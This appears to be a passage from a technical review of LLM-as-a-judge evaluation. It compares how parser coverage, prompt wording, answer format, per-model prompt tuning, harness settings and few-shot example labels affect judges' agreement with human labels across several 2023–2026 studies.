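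Mikhailov and colleagues give no error rate for the parser, but another of their experiments offers an indirect check. People read 390 explanations that judges had written in English, Norwegian and Urdu, and decided which verdict each one supported. For half of the explanations, the recorded verdict disagreed with the human label. Readers said that 87 percent of this half supported the recorded verdict and 2 percent supported the human label. If the parser had often turned correct verdicts into wrong ones, many more of these explanations would have supported the human label. The check doesn't cover the main condition, where judges gave no explanations.

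### Coverage judge by judge

Average strict compliance (76.9 percent) is well below average coverage (90.5 percent). This is partly because an output with one stray sentence fails strict compliance, even though the parser may still recover all five verdicts from it.

The table gives averages over the seven languages. Every column except the fourth refers to the main condition, in which judges gave no explanations.

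| Judge | Strict compliance (%) | Coverage (%) | Coverage with explanations (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.7 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 45.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 97.1 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 91.6 | 97.9 | 83.5 | 40.7 |
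| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 87.6 | 92.0 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.1 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 73.2 | 89.7 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 24.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 31.6 | 62.7 | 78.3 | 21.5 |

A tolerant parser helps strong judges as well as weak ones. Qwen3-32B came third, but a parser that required the exact format would have rejected about a quarter of its outputs. When Claude-Sonnet-4 assessed one criterion per call, only 72.9 percent of its outputs followed the format exactly, yet the tolerant parser recovered 99.8 percent of its verdicts.

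### What the scoring rule does to the weakest judges

Because an unreadable verdict counts as an error, a judge's accuracy can't exceed its coverage. Phi-4-mini could have scored at most 62.7 percent, even if people had agreed with every verdict the parser recovered. Under the usual formula, an unreadable verdict lowers macro-F1 slightly less than a wrong one does, because both lower recall for the label the human chose, but only a wrong verdict also lowers precision for another label.

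The three judges with the lowest coverage also have the lowest macro-F1. We can divide accuracy by coverage to get accuracy on the readable verdicts alone, which shows how much of their poor result comes from unreadable verdicts. In English, this adjustment changes the order of the four lowest-scoring judges.

| Judge (English, P1) | Coverage (%) | Accuracy, unreadable verdicts as errors (%) | Accuracy on readable verdicts (%) |
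|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 69.0 | 21.3 | 30.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 52.3 | 18.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 9.0 | 28.8 |

GPT-4o-mini leads this group under the official rule but comes last when only readable verdicts count. Neither ranking is definitive, because the readable verdicts may come from easier pairs. But the table shows that GPT-4o-mini's lead in English comes from its formatting.

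In Yoruba, the unreadable verdicts may have a different cause. Phi-4-mini's coverage there was 1.9 percent, or 19 verdicts out of 1,000, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's was 12.9 percent. Across all judges, 23 to 26 percent of Yoruba verdicts were unreadable under each of the three prompts, so changing the prompt did not solve the problem. The prompts were also in Yoruba, so these small models may not have understood the task. In that case, counting the missing verdicts as errors seems fair. In English, Phi-4-mini's coverage was 99.0 percent with P0, so it could produce readable verdicts when the format suited it.

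### Better judging or better formatting?

In another condition, Mikhailov and colleagues asked judges to explain each verdict in one or two sentences (a "rationale") before giving it. For the three judges with the lowest coverage, this raised coverage by 10.9 percentage points on average and macro-F1 by 7.0 points, but six of the other nine judges got worse.

Some of the 7.0 points must come from formatting, because verdicts that had counted as errors became readable. Coverage for the three judges rose from about 70 to 81 percent, and their macro-F1 had averaged 23.8 before that. If the additional verdicts were as good as the earlier ones, macro-F1 would have risen by at most about 4 points. The remaining 3 points or so would then come from better verdicts. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over languages in which coverage differed widely.

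Other results also suggest that the verdicts themselves changed. Mikhailov and colleagues repeated the comparison after excluding every judge-language pair with more than 15 percent unreadable verdicts in either condition. Macro-F1 still rose by 2.4 points, and accuracy on readable verdicts rose by 3.9. In Spanish, average coverage was 96.8 percent both with and without explanations, yet macro-F1 rose by 4.8 points.

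Even so, higher agreement may not mean more careful judging. Judges call far fewer ties than people do, so anything that makes them call more ties will tend to raise agreement. The benefit of explanations also depends on the setup. When judges assessed each criterion in a separate call, explanations raised average coverage from 91.7 to 92.5 percent but lowered macro-F1 by 1.5 points.

To separate the two effects better, researchers could score the three judges only on verdicts that were readable in both conditions, which would remove the effect of coverage. They could also check the unreadable outputs by hand and record any verdicts they find.

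The third option is to enforce the format without asking for explanations. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) could not parse about 24 percent of one judge's verdicts because a length limit cut off the end of the replies, where the verdict was. It then switched to structured output, in which the reply must contain a separate verdict field with one of the permitted labels. If the three small judges in PRIMEAPE gained about 7 points from structured output alone, formatting would explain the improvement.

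### One annotator per pair, one reply per call

A single annotator labelled each pair, and a second person reviewed the work. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore can't measure how often two people would independently choose the same label. Without that figure, we don't know how close Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy of 68.8 percent is to the rate at which people agree with one another.

Annotators also labelled 95.1 percent of the French pairs as ties on naturalness, but only 2.5 percent of the Hindi pairs. This gap seems more likely to come from different uses of the tie label than from a real difference in the responses. If so, a model's score for judging naturalness in French depends heavily on whether it uses the tie label the way one small group of annotators did.

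Using one reply per call affects the comparison of explanations as well as the ranking. Mikhailov and colleagues calculated uncertainty ranges by resampling the instructions, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of instructions, but not how much they would change if the same judge answered the same prompt again.

The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have replaced the strongest of them. Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 already had almost complete coverage, so unreadable verdicts are probably a minor problem for today's leading models when the task is this simple. Small models are still attractive as judges because they are cheap to run, but the three small open models in PRIMEAPE lost from a quarter to more than a third of their verdicts.

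## Experiments on the prompt: one wording for all judges or one for each

The ranking of PRIMEAPE's judges changed with the prompt, but its three prompts differed in several ways at once, and each was run only once. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher has to keep the judge and the items the same, change only the instruction, and measure how often the judge changes its verdict when given the same input again. Several experiments from 2026 do at least part of this.

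### Two wordings and an unchanged repeat

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. The judges decided whether a statement was true (250 items), how coherent a summary was on a scale from 1 to 5 (250), which of two passages answered a query better (250), and which of two responses people had preferred (130). The team wrote five instructions for each task and used two on each item. One pair for the first task was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

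Each judge also answered the same prompt a second time, which shows how much its answers vary when the wording stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8 percent of the time when the prompt was repeated, but only 79.2 percent of the time when the wording changed. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points. The table gives the average drop for each task.

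| Task | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement (points) | Judges included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 19 |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 5.7 | 24 |
| Preference | A or B | 4.5 | 20 |
| Relevance | A or B | 3.4 | 24 |

The number of judges varies mainly because the averages exclude any judge that agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time on an unchanged prompt. Such a judge's agreement is already low, so a new wording appears to reduce it very little, which can make an erratic judge look stable.

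The large loss on coherence comes mostly from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings had moved by a single point. For a choice between two responses, the figures for preference and relevance are the better guide, and there about one verdict in 20 to 30 changed. The team had set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After accounting for several judges coming from the same company, they could show that the loss exceeded 2 points for coherence and factuality, but not for the two pairwise tasks.

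For a fair comparison, the differences between judges matter more than the average loss. On the preference task, it ranged from zero for one DeepSeek judge to 13.1 points for Llama 4 Scout. Two teams that wrote slightly different prompts would therefore get nearly the same verdicts from some judges and noticeably different ones from others. Size did not predict which judges were stable. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the largest lost the most on relevance.

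Unreadable outputs explain little of this, at least on coherence, where they made up no more than 0.8 percent of any judge's outputs. Claude Sonnet was an exception on the relevance task. It refused to answer 24.7 percent of the time, another 22.4 percent of its outputs were malformed, and its answers matched on only 78.9 percent of repeated prompts.

JudgeSense measures whether a judge is consistent, not whether it is right. If a new wording makes five correct verdicts wrong and five wrong verdicts correct, ten verdicts change, but the judge agrees with people as often as before.

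The results also depend on the two instructions meaning the same thing, which no independent person or model checked for this release. A mistake here can easily look like instability in the judge. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which the team withdrew, one factuality template reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that answered correctly both times appeared to have changed its verdict.

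### Verdicts change more than agreement with people does

JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on ten questions with two good responses each. Each judge compared each pair 20 times under one prompt and 20 times under another. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

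Some of these changes could be chance. In the same study, a majority of 20 verdicts differed from a majority of 50 about 3 percent of the time, so two sets of 20 under one prompt might disagree in about one case out of 20. Five changes are clearly more than that, but with 20 cases the true rate could be between about 9 and 49 percent. Yagubyan also chose responses of similar quality, which makes changes more likely, and the second prompt added step-by-step instructions. The experiment is good evidence that a different prompt can reverse a close decision, but it doesn't show how often a mere paraphrase would do so.

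In a much larger experiment, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five wordings of each judge prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues took existing prompts, had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each, and asked people to confirm that the task was still the same. They ran five judge models on 12 datasets, for 825 combinations of judge, prompt and task. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, counting the same judge under each of its five wordings as a separate rater.

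Five runs of the same judge with an unchanged prompt reached a kappa of 0.89. Under five different wordings, kappa was far lower: the paper's text gives 0.24, but the average in its main table is 0.40. Ten human annotators who worked from the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80. On rating scales, Fleiss' kappa treats a change from 7 to 8 as the same disagreement as a change from 1 to 10, so it probably makes the judges look more erratic than they are. But kappa was also low on several tasks that had only yes-or-no answers.

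The wording hardly changed the judges' agreement with people. Subasic and colleagues had human ratings for three of the datasets and correlated the judges' scores with them under each wording. The table also shows the results of averaging a judge's five scores for each item.

| Dataset | Original prompt | Best of the five prompts | Average of five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
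| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The best wording improved the correlation by at most 0.02. We would expect this if each wording caused different errors but about the same number. Averaging helped much more, perhaps because errors that differ between wordings partly cancel. Subasic and colleagues did not compare averaging with five calls under a single wording, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls.

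The changes still affected how a judge ranked other models. On factual questions from the SQuAD v2 dataset, 43.3 percent of rank positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third among four models. In one dialogue test, the ranking never changed. Each ranking used 100 items, so models of similar quality could easily swap places.

Larger changes to a prompt can affect agreement with people more. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five recent judges six versions of each rubric and compared their combined verdicts with human labels on three datasets. A plain rewrite by Claude Opus 5.5 changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset. But on HealthBench, where judges decide whether a medical answer meets a written criterion, the benchmark's official grading template did worse than the original guideline, with a macro-F1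 of 0.619 compared with 0.681. The official template also asks for an explanation before the verdict, so the two prompts differ in procedure as well as wording.

In the main experiment, Han and Kim found the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude rewrite them. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance, rose from 0.577 to 0.646), but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. A team that chooses a shared prompt because its judges agree under it may therefore be choosing a common interpretation that people don't share.

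### Tags or JSON

While Bellibatlu and colleagues changed how the question was asked, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the answer in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. Their judge, Qwen3.5-397B, read conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot and decided whether the chatbot had agreed with a claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to answer. Under the original prompt, the judge had to put its verdict between two tags. Under a second prompt, it had to answer in JSON, a format that stores each part of an answer in a named field.

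The judge read the same 300 conversations under both prompts. It gave valid verdicts under both for 299 of them, and the two verdicts matched for 275 of those (92.0 percent). The most common change was from "neutral" to "agree", which happened eight times.

The JSON prompt also told the judge to give its evidence and reasons before the verdict, so the 24 changes may not come from the format. Nogueira and colleagues did not repeat the original prompt to see how often the judge would change its verdict anyway, so some changes may not come from the prompt at all. The test therefore suggests that switching between tags and JSON has at most a modest effect for this large model. Different judges given the same conversations and prompt agreed less often, 77.7 to 90.0 percent of the time. A small model that struggles with JSON could give quite different results, as PRIMEAPE's coverage figures suggest.

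### Fifteen methods in one prompting style

Published judging methods usually come with their own prompts, so comparing them also compares different prompt writers. In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this difference by writing prompts for 15 methods in a single style. They ran the methods with 25 open models on four datasets of response pairs. The simplest method, the base protocol, just asks which response is better. Others make the judge explain its decision first, write its own answer for comparison, or play several characters who debate the pair.

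The models ranked in almost the same order under the base protocol as on average across all 15 methods. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.983, where 1 would mean an identical order. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single protocol is probably enough to compare models as judges.

This is the best evidence in favour of one shared prompt, but it applies mainly to models that are far apart in accuracy. Average accuracy across the 15 methods ranged from 50.3 percent, about chance, to 84.2 percent, and almost any prompt would rank the best of these models above the worst. Nearer the middle, GLM-4-9B ranked seventh of the 25 under the base protocol and twelfth on average. A team trying to show a two-point improvement over a strong baseline faces a comparison more like those in the middle of the ranking than one between the best and worst models.

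Liu and colleagues used a common style for their prompts, so they did not test different wordings of the same method, which they list as a limitation. Their results show what happens when the procedure changes but the general style of the prompt does not.

The method with the highest average accuracy, which analyses each response separately before comparing them, worked especially well with weak models, while strong models did better when they first wrote evaluation criteria and a reference answer. With the best method for each dataset, models gained between 2.5 and 9.4 points over the base protocol, and weaker models tended to gain more. These gains are probably overestimates, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of 14 alternatives on the same items they used to measure the gains.

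The best template also depends on the items. In JudgeBench, GPT-4o did better with the long Arena-Hard template than with a short one. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 85.7 percent with the short base prompt and 83.0 percent with the Arena-Hard template, although it did better with the longer template on the MT-Bench pairs. A template that works well on one benchmark is therefore not a neutral choice for another.

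### A separate prompt for each model

The alternative to a shared prompt is to have a program search for a good prompt for each model. The best-documented experiments of this kind test how well models answer questions rather than judge answers, so their results apply to judges only by analogy.

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used HELM, a collection of benchmarks that normally gives every model the same fixed prompt, and DSPy, a framework that builds prompts from parts and can search for better ones. Six models answered questions from seven benchmarks under HELM's own prompt and four alternatives. Two of the alternatives came from optimizers, which tried different sets of worked examples for each model. One optimizer also tried different instructions. Every model got the same number of trials, and the optimizers never saw the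 test questions.

When each model used the best of the five prompts for it, average accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points, and the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in many subjects, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1 to 76.3 percent under HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 80.6 to 78.4 percent with their best prompts. On a test of medical calculations, Claude went from 13 points behind o3 Mini to slightly ahead. Some of the other changes in rank are small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

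Most of the improvement came from a better shared prompt, so this is not a strong case for giving each model its own. The table shows the averages over all six models and seven benchmarks.

| Prompt | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 60.5 |
| The same instruction in DSPy's layout | 61.4 |
| The same, with a request to reason step by step | 66.2 |
| The best prompt for each model | 66.6 |

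Most of the gain came from asking every model, in the same words, to reason step by step. Choosing a separate prompt for each model added only another 0.4 points on average, though it added 1.4 points for the smallest model, Qwen3 4B. A poor shared prompt can thus hurt some models much more than others, and a good shared prompt may fix most of the problem.

*Optimization before Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar experiment on public benchmarks and a company's internal ones. Optimizing the prompt for each model again changed the rankings considerably, and the paper recommends doing so before choosing a model for a particular job.

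There are two reasons not to apply these numbers directly to judges. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helps a model work out a dose or solve an equation, but in tests by Liu and colleagues it slightly lowered the judges' average accuracy, from 66.2 to 65.6 percent. Some of the prompt sensitivity in question answering may also come from how programs match answers, as *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues. Still, for judges too, a fixed prompt measures how well a model works with that prompt, and it puts some models at a greater disadvantage than others.

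The older form of this question concerned models fine-tuned for judging. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them, including JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, and changed each judge's official prompt only as much as a new task required. On data similar to their training sets, these judges could match or beat GPT-4. They did much worse outside their training format, for example when a judge trained to compare two responses had to grade one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models worked as task-specific classifiers rather than general judges.

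These judges are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows that the official-prompt convention is limited because a familiar layout can't give a judge an ability its training did not cover.

### Three ways to score a judge

Much of the disagreement about fair prompts comes from people measuring different things. Let s(m, p) be the agreement of judge m with the reference labels under prompt p. A researcher with several prompts can report at least three numbers for each judge.

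- **The fixed-prompt score** is s(m, p) for one prompt p, which is the same for every judge.
- **The mean score** is the average of s(m, p) over a set of prompts, also the same for every judge.
- **The tuned score** is s(m, p) for the prompt that suits judge m best. The researcher chooses this prompt on one set of items, measures the score on another, and gives every judge the same budget for the search.

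Suppose judge X agrees with people on 80, 70 and 60 percent of items under three prompts, while judge Y agrees on 72 percent under each.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Judge Y | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Leader | X by 8 | Y by 2 | Y by 12 | Y by 2 | X by 8 |

Judge X is better for someone who will find and use Prompt 1, and judge Y for someone who will write a reasonable prompt without testing it.

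The fixed-prompt score shows which judge does better with one particular prompt. It is the right measure when that prompt will stay in use, as on a public leaderboard with a standard template. It also takes little work to obtain and is easy to reproduce, and nobody can improve a judge's result by working harder on its prompt. But the choice of prompt can decide which judge wins, as the example shows, so the prompt should not come from the team behind one of the judges or, like HREF's, from a search that used only one of them.

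The mean score estimates how well a judge does with a prompt that nobody has adapted to it. This is useful if many different people will write prompts for the judge, and it makes the result depend less on one lucky or unlucky wording. But the mean still depends on which prompts are in the set. If we added a fourth prompt under which X scored 90 and Y again scored 72, X's mean would rise to 75 and X would overtake Y. A mean over five paraphrases is also weak evidence of how a judge would do with a template that uses a different procedure. The mean doesn't show how much the scores vary, so a reader should see X's score of 60 as well as its mean of 70.

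The mean score describes a judge that uses one prompt at a time. Subasic and colleagues instead averaged a judge's answers to each item before comparing them with the human ratings, which in effect creates a new judge that needs five calls per item.

A tuned score is most useful to a company that plans to choose a judge, spend a week on its prompt and then run it a million times. It is also the natural comparison for a new judging method whose inventors have already tuned their own prompt. In the example, a team that owned judge Y and tested X only with Prompt 3 could report a 12-point lead over X, even though X reaches 80 percent with a tuned prompt.

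The separate set of items matters because the best of many results is partly luck. Suppose Y's true agreement is 72 percent under each of forty prompts, and a team tries them all on the same 100 items. If the luck were independent for each prompt, the best result would average about 82 percent. Because the prompts share items, the inflation would be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of prompts. Measuring the winning prompt on new items would bring the figure back to 72 percent on average.

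A small search can also pick the wrong prompt. If the search uses 50 items and we again treat the results as independent, Prompt 2 would appear better than Prompt 1 for judge X about one time in eight. X's tuned score would then be 70 instead of 80, and Y would win.

An equal budget can be defined in several ways. Aali and colleagues gave each model the same number of optimizer trials, which is a clear rule. A team could also count labelled items, calls, money or hours of human work, but equalizing one of these can leave another unequal. For example, the same number of calls costs far more for a large judge than for a small one. Even with equal trials, judge X has an advantage over judge Y if all the candidate prompts are variations on a template written for X.

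A researcher can use more than one of these measures. Running every judge under three shared prompts gives the fixed-prompt scores, their mean and their spread. Only the tuned score needs extra items.

### The same words under different conditions

Judges given the same text still receive different inputs, because chat models use special markers around the user's message and these differ between developers. A company's interface adds the markers automatically, but a researcher who runs an open model may have to add them and can get them wrong. Many models also accept a system prompt, a separate instruction that comes before the user's message, so the same rubric may be in the system prompt for one judge and in the user's message for another.

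The software around a judge can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same items through direct calls and through an agent harness, a program that manages a model's work on longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On an unchanged prompt, Haiku's agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8 percent with direct calls to 68.4 percent in the harness. This 31-point drop is larger than the 20.6-point drop caused by rewording the prompt with direct calls. Every answer in the harness was readable, so a check of coverage would not have revealed the problem.

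Even a basic setting such as temperature may not be available for every judge. In the main JudgeSense experiment, 24 judges ran at a temperature of zero, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not accept a temperature setting and ran at its provider's default.

Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because their reasoning may count towards the output limit. Han and Kim let the settings differ across their five-judge panel. The limits below are for judges that had to return only a score.

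| Judge | Reasoning setting | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low effort, thinking on | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low effort, no thinking before the answer | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Thinking off | 64 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Low effort | 512 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 512 |

Claude Opus 5.5 also had a limit of 64 tokens at first. In a trial run, its reasoning used up the space and cut off 9 of 90 outputs, so Han and Kim raised the limit. If they had kept 64 tokens for every judge, the largest model on the panel would have lost a tenth of its verdicts for a reason unrelated to its judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead gave all their judges 1,024 tokens. A high shared limit is simpler to defend, provided it leaves enough room for the judge that writes the most.

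Instead of identical settings, Han and Kim required every judge to pass the same test before the experiment began. They wrote 30 practice items, half of them clearly good and half clearly bad, and ran them in the output formats the study would use. To pass, a judge had to meet these conditions:

- After at most one retry, the parser could read every output, and none was cut off.
- No more than 10 percent of the first attempts were unreadable.
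- The judge never scored a bad item above the good item paired with it, and gave equal scores to at most one pair.
- The good items had a higher average score than the bad ones.

Each judge started at the lowest reasoning setting its provider offered, and a judge that failed could move up one step, once. This gives every judge a working setup, but the judges then differ in how much they reason as well as in which model they are, so the study cannot separate the two effects. That is a problem for a researcher who wants to know which model judges better, though it may not matter to a buyer who wants to compare usable judges.

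The test caught several problems that had little to do with judging. Han and Kim had planned to use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it failed the format check, and its replacement, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had the same trouble. The cause was Google's batch service, which processes many requests together. It ignored the setting meant to enforce the output format. In a controlled test, none of 20 outputs from the batch service followed the required format, while all 20 from direct calls did. Han and Kim had therefore replaced the first model because of a fault in the connection. Score-only answers had passed the check anyway, so a team that tested only those would have missed the fault.

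The wording also caused a problem, because some HealthBench criteria include an instruction to fill in a field called "criteria_met", while Han and Kim's format required only a score. They made the instruction uniform and reran the affected Claude judgments. With these repairs, only 27 of the study's 129,770 outputs remained unreadable after one retry.

Two judges returned a readable but wrong label on a HealthBench criterion that passes a response only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response asked such questions and therefore failed, but then returned "true", the label for a pass. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, made the same mistake without an explanation. A parser that returns "true" here has read the output correctly, so only the comparison between good and bad items exposes the error.

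The two judges then got different remedies. GPT-6 Luna failed the check on the order of good and bad items and moved to a higher reasoning setting. Haiku had given the good and the bad response the same score, but Han and Kim changed the rule to allow one tied pair, so Haiku passed unchanged. They disclose the change and report that it would not have affected the result of any of 67 earlier checks. Still, they made it after Haiku had failed, so the rule was no longer quite the same for every judge.

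## Experiments on the single worked example

A worked example, such as the Canberra item in the one-shot template above, shows the judge the format and how to apply the rubric. It may also bias the judge toward the example's verdict. For instance, a judge that has just seen B win may choose B more often.

Researchers usually add examples to teach the judge the rubric. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes several projects that do this by putting human assessments into the judge's prompt. One of them, ALLURE, keeps adding cases in which the judge's assessment was far off.

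Researchers knew about the pull towards the example's own verdict before language models became common as judges. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, trace it to research on GPT-3 and similar models. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-3, when classifying texts, favoured the most common label among its examples. A year later, Min and colleagues found that the mix of labels in the examples affected a model's output more than whether the examples were correct. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, cite the same work for the more useful effect that models learn from examples which labels are available and what form the answer should take.

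### MT-Bench's test with three examples

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues added three solved examples to the MT-Bench judge prompt, one in which A was better, one in which B was better and one tie. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna wrote the responses in these examples, and GPT-4 wrote the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues then repeated their position-bias test on the same 80 pairs of answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

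| Judge | Examples | Consistent in both orders | Favours first | Favours second | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | None | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude-v1 | Three | 63.7 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Three | 55.0 | 16.2 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | None | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | Three | 77.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |

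All three judges became more consistent, but GPT-3.5's bias moved from the first position to the second. Each verdict appeared once in the examples, so an unequal mix of labels can't explain the change. The order of the examples might explain it, since Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that order alone can change a model's accuracy by up to 30 points.

GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same. One possible reason is that the tie example encouraged GPT-4 to declare more ties. The two answers in each pair came from the same model, so a tie was often reasonable, and a judge that declares a tie whichever answer comes first counts as consistent. The paper does not report how many of the consistent verdicts were ties. Zheng and colleagues warned that a consistent judge may not be accurate, and they kept the prompt without examples, partly because the longer prompt made each call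 four times as expensive.

The format errors are too few to interpret. Claude-v1 went from one wrong output to three, and GPT-3.5 from two to none.

### Four examples, three of them "Yes"

Ahmad and colleagues tested the influence of the labels directly. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, read a question about a short video, a reference answer and an answer from the video model LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. It then accepted or rejected the video model's answer, rather than comparing two responses. The researchers trained neither model, so only the prompts could change the results.

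The judge's verdict was whichever word, "Yes" or "No", it gave the higher probability. This method should always produce a label, but the paper also mentions unparseable outputs, which it counts as rejections. Dropping them did not change how the example sets ranked within each condition.

The questions came from two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people independently decided whether to accept each of 200 answers per dataset. They agreed on 85 and 86 percent of the answers, respectively, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. On these items the video model gave the same answers under every prompt, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge.

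Each prompt contained a set of four solved items, and the sets differed in how many items ended in "Yes". The agreement figures below are calculated from the paper's counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

| Examples labelled "Yes" | NExT-QA: accepted (%) | NExT-QA: agreement with people (%) | MSVD-QA: accepted (%) | MSVD-QA: agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 69.5 |
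| 2 of 4 (set S4) | 55.5 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| 2 of 4 (set S5) | 55.0 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 70.5 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0 | 63.5 | 83.0 | 67.5 |
| Human consensus | 56.5 | | 63.5 | |

When three of the four examples had the verdict "Yes", the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. The gap was at most 1.5 points when three of the four had the verdict "No".

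A researcher who compares judges only by percent agreement could miss a very lenient one. With the "Yes"-heavy set, agreement on NExT-QA was 63.5 percent, between the figures for the two balanced sets, because the judge accepted more good answers as well as more bad ones. This leniency would also give the video model a much higher score. On the full NExT-QA test, the judge accepted 82.2 percent of answers with the "Yes"-heavy set, compared with an average of 55.4 percent with the other three.

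The two balanced sets also differed from each other, by 6.5 points of agreement on one dataset and 7.5 on the other. With 200 items, some of that difference may be chance, but it suggests that the choice of examples still matters when the labels are balanced.

Ahmad and colleagues think the effect runs in one direction because the judge already tends to accept answers. "Yes" examples would strengthen that tendency, while "No" examples would first have to overcome it. The researchers did not record the probabilities that could confirm this. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases, which doesn't suggest a tendency to accept. But the human acceptance rate is on the high side, because Claude chose the more lenient annotator's verdict when the two disagreed. The jump of roughly 20 to 30 points between sets does not depend on the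 human rate.

### One example, drawn five times

In a second experiment, Ahmad and colleagues used one example at a time and repeated the test with five different examples. The table shows the share of answers the judge accepted on the full test sets. The paper calls this figure accuracy, but it does not compare the verdicts with human labels.

| Example | Its verdict | NExT-QA (%) | MSVD-QA (%) |
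|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.1 | 77.7 |
| S1 | Not classified | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| S2 | No | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| S3 | Yes | 58.4 | 78.7 |
| S4 | No | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| S5 | Yes | 63.6 | 78.1 |

On NExT-QA, the results span 18 points. A team that drew S1 would report a 16.1-point gain in accuracy from one example. The average gain over the five draws was 5.9 points, which Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish from zero with so few draws. On MSVD-QA, the average was 3.4 points below the result without an example.

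The label explains some of the spread. Acceptance was 5.1 points higher with the two "Yes" examples than with the two "No" examples on NExT-QA, and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA. This comparison excludes S1, which the team drew before it began to control the labels. But the two "No" examples differed by 5.7 and 12.0 points, so an example's content seems to matter at least as much as its label.

How much of the spread comes from the judge is less clear, because the video model also saw the example. Ahmad and colleagues argue that an example with a long answer makes the video model write longer answers, which helps on NExT-QA, where the reference answers are often phrases, and hurts on MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words. Yet on the 200 items they checked in each dataset, the video model's answers did not change with the prompt. If that held for the full test sets, the judge alone would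 account for the 18 points.

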